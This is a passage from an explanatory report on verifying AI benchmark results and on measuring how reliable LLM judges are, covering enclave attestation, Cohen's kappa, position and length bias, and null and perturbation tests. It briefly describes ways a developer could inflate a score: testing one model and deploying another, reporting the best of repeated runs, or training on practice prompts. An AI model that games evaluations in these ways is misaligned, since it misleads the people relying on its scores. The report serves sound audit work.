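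The computing time for refereed re-computation is easier to predict. Two providers that each take 98% longer than normal together use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. The real multiple is probably higher, because the 98% is measured against ordinary software that also uses 32-bit numbers, and many providers run models faster at 16 bits.

### Deployment, training and grading

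A valid signature or proof shows that particular code turned particular inputs into a particular score. But customers see only a product name, so a developer could test one version of a model in an enclave and sell another under the same name. It could also keep the weights and change the system prompt, which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* gives as a reason an audited system may no longer represent the deployed one.

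Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in an enclave as well. Before the service starts, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches that of the audited model. It then signs every reply, so customers can link the answers they receive to the audit result. *AViD Workshop 2026* considers it feasible with current methods to prove which model version is running, and notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that links outputs to specific weights.

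Even an honest developer may have to test a smaller copy of a model. The enclave prototype did not have enough memory for the full Llama model, so it used a quantised copy, and the chip signed a statement that this copy came from the original. The copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit model on a GPU scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a different context size. The signed score is accurate for the copy but would be misleading if reported for the original.

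Signatures also can't show how many times someone ran the test, so a publisher could run it several times and report the best result. In the same study, the quantised model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on three CPU set-ups, a spread the team attributes to random sampling. A public log of every run would expose the repeated runs, but whoever controls the server could cut its connection before a bad result reached the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such denial-of-service attacks from the threats their design covers.

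An enclave also doesn't show what the model learned before the test. In the DeepMind pilot, the enclave kept the prompts from leaking during the evaluation, which protects them for later use, but it could not show that the model had never trained on similar prompts. MLCommons, for instance, publishes 12,000 practice prompts for its safety benchmark AILuminate and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* A developer could train on the practice prompts and improve its official score without seeing any of the private ones.

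Proofs of training might eventually help show whether a model trained on test items. *zkLLMPoT* measured how long part of this work takes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion parameters, and proving the covered operations for a 512-token sample took up to 131 seconds. LLMs train on trillions of tokens. Even with a complete proof of what the model trained on, someone would have to search that data for items resembling the test and decide how similar an item must be to count.

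A grader can still be wrong when it runs inside an enclave. MLCommons grades AILuminate responses with a group of specially tuned models. An enclave could prove that exactly those models graded the responses, but its signature would be valid even if they had rated unsafe responses as safe.

Confidentiality can make such errors harder to find. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, only the overall result leaves the enclave, so outsiders cannot read the transcripts or regrade the answers. The test code could also output an encrypted copy of the transcripts for an agreed reviewer to open later, and include the copy's hash in the signed statement. The reviewer could then compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of human experts.

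## Comparing LLM judges with human labels

An enclave or a proof can confirm which judge graded Model X's answers, but not how often that judge was right. To estimate that, researchers run a meta-evaluation, comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels. The result depends heavily on who made the labels, how the labelers handled borderline cases and which measure of agreement the researchers report.

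### The standard design

The labels come from people or from something that can be checked, such as the known answer to a maths problem. The sample should resemble the material the judge will grade, and the judge must not see the labels.

The legal benchmark *PLawBench* (2026) used this design to choose its judge. Its developers sampled at least 10% of the questions from each legal domain and had three legal experts grade every response. Of three candidate judges, they picked Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, whose scores correlated most strongly with the experts' scores. Correlation shows whether a judge gives higher scores to the answers that experts score higher, so a judge that scores every answer too high could still correlate well with the experts.

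When the verdict is a category, such as "correct" or "incorrect", researchers usually report how often judge and label match.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. It can look impressive when most labels are the same. Suppose experts grade 100 answers from a strong model and an LLM judge grades the same 100:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
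|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Judge: incorrect | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raw agreement is (88 + 4)/100, or 92%. But the judge missed six of the ten wrong answers, and a judge that passed every answer would have reached 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, written as a fraction. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the judge and label would match if the judge assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions. In the example, p_e is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10, or 0.852, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.852)/(1 − 0.852), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0. If half the answers had been correct and the judge had passed half, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

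### A comparison of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs, including repeats and swapped orderings for separate tests of consistency and bias. In all three benchmarks, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. The labels differ:

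- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with votes from human experts, who could choose either answer or a tie.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built them from difficult datasets in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and the label marks the answer that is objectively correct.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the choice came from people or from a strong model such as GPT-4.

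The table shows nine of the 21 judges, with each judge's rank by kappa in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench raw | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench raw | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench raw | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.964 | 0.841 (2) | 0.956 | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.956 | 0.875 (1) | 0.943 | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.486 (3) | 0.791 | 0.545 (13) | 0.921 | 0.826 (12) |
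| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.664 | 0.283 (20) | 0.892 | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 (7) | 0.812 | 0.606 (9) | 0.940 | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 (8) | 0.667 | 0.309 (18) | 0.883 | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.868 | 0.715 (5) | 0.920 | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 | 0.392 (20) | 0.656 | 0.271 (21) | 0.852 | 0.679 (19) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 (21) | 0.696 | 0.372 (16) | 0.901 | 0.798 (15) |

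Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on the other. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

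Some of this reshuffling is noise. The ten judges ranked 8th to 17th on MT-Bench have kappas within 2.1 points of one another. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, each kappa would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a different set of questions could easily change the order of those ten judges. Llama's fall is far too large to be noise. Its kappa on JudgeBench is 0.283, with a standard error of about five points, while two judges that ranked below it on MT-Bench, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, scored above 0.7.

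The team also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models to keep the judges comparable. The results may therefore understate how well those models judge hard problems when they can reason first.

Kappa can be 0 even when a judge agrees with nearly all the labels. This can happen on RewardBench because some software for running generative judges on it always puts the chosen answer first, so every label is "A". If a judge picks A on 95% of items, its raw agreement is 0.95, but the agreement expected by chance is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. For this reason, the team had predicted kappas of no more than 0.05. After they randomised the order of the answers, as RewardBench's own script does, the kappas were between 0.616 and 0.898.

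### Why the gap is so wide on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues call the difference between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". This difference ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points on MT-Bench, and they conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad.

Chance correction alone can't explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 and its kappa of 0.511. That would require an expected agreement of about 0.69, whereas balanced two-way labels give an expected agreement of 0.5 and a kappa of about 0.70. The paper attributes the gap to balanced three-way labels (A, B or tie), for which it puts the expected agreement at about a third. But that would make kappa about 0.77, even further from the reported figure.

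On the other two benchmarks, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is what chance correction normally produces. With balanced two-way labels, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so the gap should equal 1 − p_o.

| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Expected gap (points) | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 16.9 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9 | 23.7 |
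| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8 | 10.2 |

The gaps on JudgeBench and RewardBench are close to the expected size. The gap on MT-Bench is more than 20 points larger than expected, and MT-Bench is the only one of the three where people could vote for a tie.

Ties are the likely explanation. The paper's raw agreement leaves out every item that people labelled a tie. The paper doesn't state whether kappa leaves them out too, but it lists MT-Bench's format as "A/B/Tie". If kappa includes ties, it covers a harder set of items than raw agreement does, because judges and people often disagree about whether two answers are equally good.

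The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn votes without ties and 66% with them. With a chance level of one third, 66% gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.49, which is close to the score of the best of the 21 judges. Including ties accounts for 19 points of the drop from 0.85 to 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17.

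This split is only approximate for the newer study. Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4's choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped, and the newer study may not have done so. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others recompute both measures on the same items. Their advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still sound, because skewed labels can give a poor judge high raw agreement. But about half of the "deflation" on MT-Bench probably comes from a change in which items they counted.

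### How well people agree with each other

The 21 judges, with kappas of 0.376 to 0.511, agreed with the MT-Bench experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The 58 experts, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Two experts voting on the same first-turn comparison agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% (a kappa of roughly 0.45) when they were included. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 for a subset of the votes, using a version of kappa for more than two raters.

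A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat human agreement as a ceiling. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 81% of the time, q is about 0.89, so a perfect judge would match a randomly chosen expert on about 89% of items. The best of the 21 judges reached 85%. If the assumptions are roughly right, that judge is only about four points below a perfect one, which would help explain why MT-Bench barely distinguishes strong judges.

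Some disagreements may also be due to human error. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng's team showed them GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. Voters said it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have been correcting an oversight or deferring to a fluent explanation, so people who label answers for a meta-evaluation should finish before they see the judge's verdicts.

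### Preference labels and correctness labels

The votes in MT-Bench record which answer people preferred, while the labels in JudgeBench record which answer is correct. A judge can agree well with one set and poorly with the other, as Llama 3.3 70B did. A confident, well-organised answer may deserve a vote on a writing task, but a maths answer with the same qualities is still incorrect if its final number is wrong.

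LLMs have improved quickly at judging correctness. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing on JudgeBench. In the 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of the labels. Predicting people's preferences remains hard, however. For seven recent judges, *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores between 67% and 94% on JudgeBench but only 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, which uses people's votes as labels. Kimi K3 scored as high as 93.5% on JudgeBench and no more than 62.4% on Arena-Expert. A judge can't predict votes on which people are divided, so the low scores do not necessarily mean the judges are weak.

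Benchmarks with the same purpose can use different kinds of label. *RewardBench 2* (2025) sorts earlier benchmarks by whether they measure correctness or agreement with the preferences of people or other LLMs. When an LLM supplied the labels, a high score may show only that the judge prefers the same answers as that LLM. RewardBench 2 measures correctness. Most of its 1,865 cases have one chosen and three rejected answers, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so a judge that guesses scores 25% on them, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

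An auditor should choose labels that match the claim behind the score. Model X's 72% is a claim about correct answers, so high agreement with human preferences would do little to support it. The judge's set-up should also match the one used to produce the score. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only three when the prompt included a solution it had first worked out separately. A judge that has a reference answer, like Model X's, may therefore do much better than its score on a benchmark without one.

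Calderon and colleagues also warn that judges may have trained on well-known public benchmarks such as MT-Bench, in which case a judge may partly be reproducing labels from its training data. Freshly labelled answers from the audited run avoid this problem and most closely match the material the judge graded.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

Averaging several people's votes removes some careless errors, but it can't settle a question that has two defensible answers. A comment may be toxic if the writer meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies use forced choice, which makes a rater pick one label even when they consider both reasonable. Raters can instead give a response set by ticking every label they could defend.

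Forcing raters to choose one label hides whether they would also have accepted the other. Suppose that for one comment, 20% of raters would accept only "toxic", 50% only "not toxic" and 30% either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the votes are 35% toxic and 65% not toxic. A second comment for which 35% of raters would accept only "toxic" and 65% only "not toxic" gets the same votes. Yet 50% of raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment, compared with 35% for the second. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic should therefore remove only the first, but can't distinguish the two from the forced votes alone.

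LLM judges also break ties in their own ways. When either label would be reasonable, an LLM may always pick "toxic", while people usually pick "not toxic". The comparison then records a disagreement, even though the LLM and the people would both accept either label. Another judge may differ from people on which labels are reasonable but happen to match their forced choices.

An early version of the study compared eight LLMs. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first when measured against response sets. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, and finds that the standard method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

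These results rest partly on simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of plausible values from the LLMs' responses. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the new method when the assumed share was small, but the difference became substantial at about 20% to 30%. Nobody yet knows the true share for most tasks.

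The remedy takes little effort if the evaluator plans for it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, with instructions on when to use it, or collecting response sets. If the forced choices already exist, an evaluator can ask people to rate a small sample using both forced choices and response sets, then estimate how they break ties. In the simulations, a sample of 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. An evaluator who can't collect more ratings should at least compare the spread of the judge's answers with the spread of human votes, instead of with the majority label.

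### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues provides a pass mark for LLM judges, which raw agreement and kappa do not. It checks whether the LLM matches the other human annotators about as well as a human annotator does. The test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

Suppose experts A, B and C label the same 100 items. For each item, the tester checks whether the LLM or A agrees with more of the other two experts, B and C. The LLM does better on 20 items, A does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the LLM is at least as good as A on 85% of items, and A is at least as good as the LLM on 80%.

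Because LLM labels are much cheaper, the tester allows the LLM to trail each human by a margin. Calderon and colleagues set this margin at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. In the example, A trails the LLM by five points with a standard error of about six, so the data clearly rule out a 20-point lead for A, and the LLM passes against A. The tester repeats the comparison for B and C, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the LLM if it passes against at least half of the experts.

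A 20-point margin is generous enough that, with enough items, a judge that trails every expert by 10 or 15 points would pass. That may be acceptable to a researcher labelling a large dataset on a small budget, but an auditor checking a safety claim might reasonably choose a smaller margin.

None of the six LLMs tested passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote on 68% of items and two experts matched each other on 66%. GPT-4o's failure does not show that it was a worse judge than a person, because the subset had only about two votes per item, and setting one expert aside usually left a single vote to compare with. When the remaining votes are few and inconsistent, the test will probably be inconclusive, which counts as a failure for the LLM.

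The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is rarely the case in crowd-sourced data. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, and repeats the comparison on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, it increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than a tenth, the default limit. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement may rise to 0.44 and its alpha may fall to 0.56.

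Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), but choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same data gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. Results depended mostly on the task. Every LLM passed on a set of restaurant reviews. High agreement between people doesn't mean that a task is easy for an LLM. On a dataset called Loneliness, three people agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90, but replacing one of them with an LLM lowered agreement to 0.61 at best.

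One image dataset came with known correct answers, so the team could use it to check the test. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less trustworthy when people barely agree. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows as people disagree more. The team recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, a level that several of their preference datasets didn't reach.

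### Choosing which items people should label

Expert labels are expensive, so an auditor may be able to afford only 50 or 100. Auditors usually pick the items to label at random, but a small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. It might contain mostly easy answers, on which the judge and the experts are bound to agree.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other LLMs to spot an unlucky sample before anyone pays for labels. The method works as follows:

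1. The judge and several other LLMs score every item, which is cheap.
2. A program calculates how well the judge agrees with the other LLMs across all the items.
3. It draws 20 random samples of the size the auditor can afford, and calculates the same agreement within each one.
4. It keeps the sample whose figure is closest to the figure for all the items.
5. People label that sample, and the auditor measures how well the judge agrees with them.

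Suppose the judge's agreement with the other LLMs is 0.70 over 5,000 answers. Agreement is 0.55 in one sample of 50 answers, 0.81 in another and 0.69 in a third. The program picks the third, which is closest to 0.70. The final estimate uses only the judge's scores and the human labels, not the other LLMs' scores.

The method assumes that a sample that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other LLMs will also misrepresent its agreement with people. If the two were unrelated, the chosen sample would be about as good as a random one. In tests on 15 datasets, the assumption held well enough for the method to reduce the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, or to reach the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. On a medical dataset, needing fewer labels would save an estimated $1,041.67 in experts' fees.

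Metric Match did better than random selection in 84% of comparisons when estimating a judge's level of agreement, but in only 65% when deciding whether that agreement exceeded a required level. Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with four measures for numerical scores, including Krippendorff's alpha and two rank correlations, but not with Cohen's kappa. An auditor whose judge returns "correct" or "incorrect" would therefore be using the method in a way that hasn't been tested.

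A random sample produces an estimate that is right on average, and standard formulas give its margin of error. Metric Match typically has a smaller error but lacks that guarantee, so a random sample is better for an auditor who has to publish a confidence interval or use the labels to correct the score for judge errors.

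## Controlled tests of judge behaviour

Comparing a judge with human labels shows how often it is wrong, but usually not why. A controlled test changes one thing in the judge's input and records whether the verdict changes. For example, swapping the order of two answers, adding blank lines or naming the model that wrote an answer should not affect the verdict, but putting a wrong number into a correct answer should.

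Tests that use harmless changes need no human labels, because the verdict should stay the same. But a judge that marks everything "correct" passes all of them. Tests with planted errors catch that judge but miss one that marks everything "incorrect", so the auditor also has to check that the judge passes good answers.

### Repeatability and position bias

Test-retest reliability is how closely a judge's verdicts agree when it grades the same items again under the same conditions. Norman and colleagues measured it by running judges three to five times at temperature zero and calculating Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. They turned off caching because a server could otherwise have returned stored replies, making the judge look perfectly repeatable.

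The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and on the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. Its flip rate is 20%. The first position wins 80 + 40 = 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, so the position bias is 0.10. If ten of the flips had favoured the first position and ten the second, the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%.

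Across the 21 judges, position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows seven judges that were also tested for repeatability.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
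| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The two most repeatable judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the most position bias. Both had reliability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10, which Norman and colleagues call the consistency-bias paradox. A judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability is no evidence against position bias.

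MiniMax M2.7 had nearly the same flip rate as Qwen but little position bias. Its verdicts were also less repeatable, so some of its flips probably came from random variation rather than the swap.

Qwen's reported position bias of 0.192 and flip rate of 18.9% do not fit the stated definition of position bias. If a judge never declares a tie, its position bias can be at most half its flip rate, as in the example above, so a bias of 0.192 would need a flip rate of at least 38%. The published bias may be the whole gap between the two positions' shares of wins, rather than half of it, or ties may have affected it. If it is the whole gap, the true values are about 0.10 for Qwen and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two would still be the most biased judges, but neither would clearly exceed the 0.10 limit. The verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release would show which explanation is correct.

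Flip rates also depend on the benchmark. The average rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, and the rate for Llama 3.3 70B more than tripled. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, flipped less often on JudgeBench.

Yang, Hou and Yang ran a similar test in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. They compared four sizes of the open model Qwen3 with four successive releases from the company MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.957), but all eight did so on some pairs.

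An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders and accept only verdicts that stay the same. This removes the advantage of going first but can lower accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), accuracy on LLMBar fell by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three of the judges with this method.

### Length

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean verdicts followed length exactly. All 21 judges scored below 0.011. The team concludes that length affects judges' verdicts much less than it did in 2023, but cautions that this result does not show the bias is gone.

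The tests used one set of instructions, one measure of length and one benchmark, with reasoning switched off or limited for several judges. The same judges could favour longer answers under a different rubric, such as one that rewards completeness. The answers behind the correlation also differed in both quality and length. If the longer answers in the sample were slightly worse, their lower quality could have hidden a preference for length.

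The values are also oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would show a correlation of more than 0.02 in either direction about a third of the time by chance. The judges graded the same pairs, so their values are not independent, but all 21 being below 0.011 is still surprising. An auditor should recompute them before relying on them.

Padding tests length bias more directly because it adds length without adding useful content. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string to answers, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* found that the direction of the bias also varies. Llama and two other judges preferred expanded answers, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the short version was missing real content, all five correctly picked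 the long one at least 88% of the time.

Another approach is to give competing answers the same length. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models summarise 200 articles, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. The models then revised their summaries until they met a word limit, which cut the average gap between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. After that, the longer summary won about 57%. Some of the drop may have come from the revisions, which could have changed more than the length.

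Longer answers also ranked higher in a medical study from late 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked the answers. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher out of eight. Longer medical answers may be more complete, so this difference may partly reflect quality rather than bias. But the study also cites an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions.

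### Harmless edits and planted errors

A program can make some edits without understanding the text. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five that work in many languages:

- dropping the last sentences, to test whether the judge notices missing information
- shuffling sentences, to test whether it notices incoherence
- changing numbers, to test whether it notices factual errors
- deleting names, to test whether it notices missing people and places
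- repeating sentences, to test whether it rewards length

Repeated sentences make an answer longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the repetitive version is rewarding length over quality.

Other edits, such as paraphrasing an answer or making it break a safety rule, usually need a language model. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the research organisation RAND that generates these tests. One LLM rewrites an answer, a second checks that the new version deserves the intended grade, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. The judge under test then grades the rewritten answer.

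The team tried the software on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected grade. Persuade consists of student essays that judges score from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, they give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is harmful or helps with misuse.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
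| Same text repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed, three versions | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Lengthened | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shortened | 47.5% | Not tested | 72.5% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. The HarmBench results fit this conclusion, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted them more than any layout change did.

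The Persuade results are harder to interpret because the scores count matches with the expected grade. A judge that gave an essay the same wrong grade before and after an edit would fail the test, even though the edit did not change its grade. Judges matched the expected grade only 37.5% of the time on repeated text, and the layout changes did not clearly make this worse. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original text would separate sensitivity to edits from ordinary grading errors.

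The low scores on rewritten answers are more worrying. On FORTRESS, judges correctly judged only half of the answers that the software had rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict. Some of the rewrites may have been too mild to change the correct verdict, though a second model and a human reviewer had both accepted them.

For AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, the software edited whole transcripts to produce one version in which the agent broke the rubric and another in which it met the rubric. Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts that broke the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, judged 11 of those 16 correctly, while the other three judges got 14 right. On the 16 transcripts that met the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12 right and the others about 15. Claude tended to miss planted violations, and Gemini tended to see violations that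 were not there.

These are pilot results, and most tests had between 10 and 16 items. A judge that gets five of ten items right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking of the four judges.

### Identical answers

If both answers in a pair are identical, the only right verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs as a null test, a test with no real difference to detect. The title compares a preference between identical answers to the small current that a light sensor produces in total darkness.

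The main study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, with two Qwen models as judges. Each judge compared an answer with an identical copy, and the same answer with one that the benchmark labels as worse. The judges did this under both a neutral prompt and a strict prompt, which set a higher bar for declaring a winner.

| Judge and prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Correct choice between different answers |
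|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |

Even with no false preferences in 102 trials, the true rate could be as high as 2.9% at 95% confidence. Usami and colleagues had decided in advance that a judge was useful only if the lower confidence limit on its rate of correct choices was at least 75%. Both judges met this threshold under the neutral prompt but missed it under the strict prompt, where the lower limit was 53.9% for Qwen2.5 and 74.5% for Qwen3.6.

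Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 declared 67 ties in 204 comparisons of different answers, up from one under the neutral prompt, and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. A judge that always declares a tie would pass the null test perfectly but be useless. Whether the strict prompt is better depends on whether a wrong choice is worse for the evaluator than a missed one.

A judge can pass the null test and still have severe position bias. In a smaller study by the same team, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. But when it compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them. The null test missed the bias because exact copies are easy to recognise, whereas real answers of equal quality almost never match word for word.

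The same model picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers. Combining these with the 40 text pairs would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 100% for blank pairs and 0% for text pairs. An auditor should report blank answers separately, since a harness may filter them out before they reach the judge.

Usami and colleagues then tested another Qwen model on 485 new items. The model again showed no preference between identical answers. It picked the better of two different answers in 86.2% of comparisons under the neutral prompt and 79.7% under the strict one, enough to pass overall. But on the benchmark's precise instruction-following section, it succeeded in only 58 of 154 cases (37.7%) under the strict prompt. The overall result would have misled an evaluator who used this judge mainly for that kind of task.

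### Revealing the author

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, tested whether judges grade the same answer differently when they know who wrote it. If they do, evaluators can hide the author's name. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models, including those three, then scored the answers twice, once without the author's name and once with it. No model scored its own answers.

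The largest reported change was on questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, where GLM 5.1 gave the Indian model Sarvam M 7.00 points more when shown its name (p = 0.0249). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the name had no effect. Across all subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B raised GPT-OSS 120B's scores by 0.94 points (p = 0.0042). Most changes on factual questions were small.

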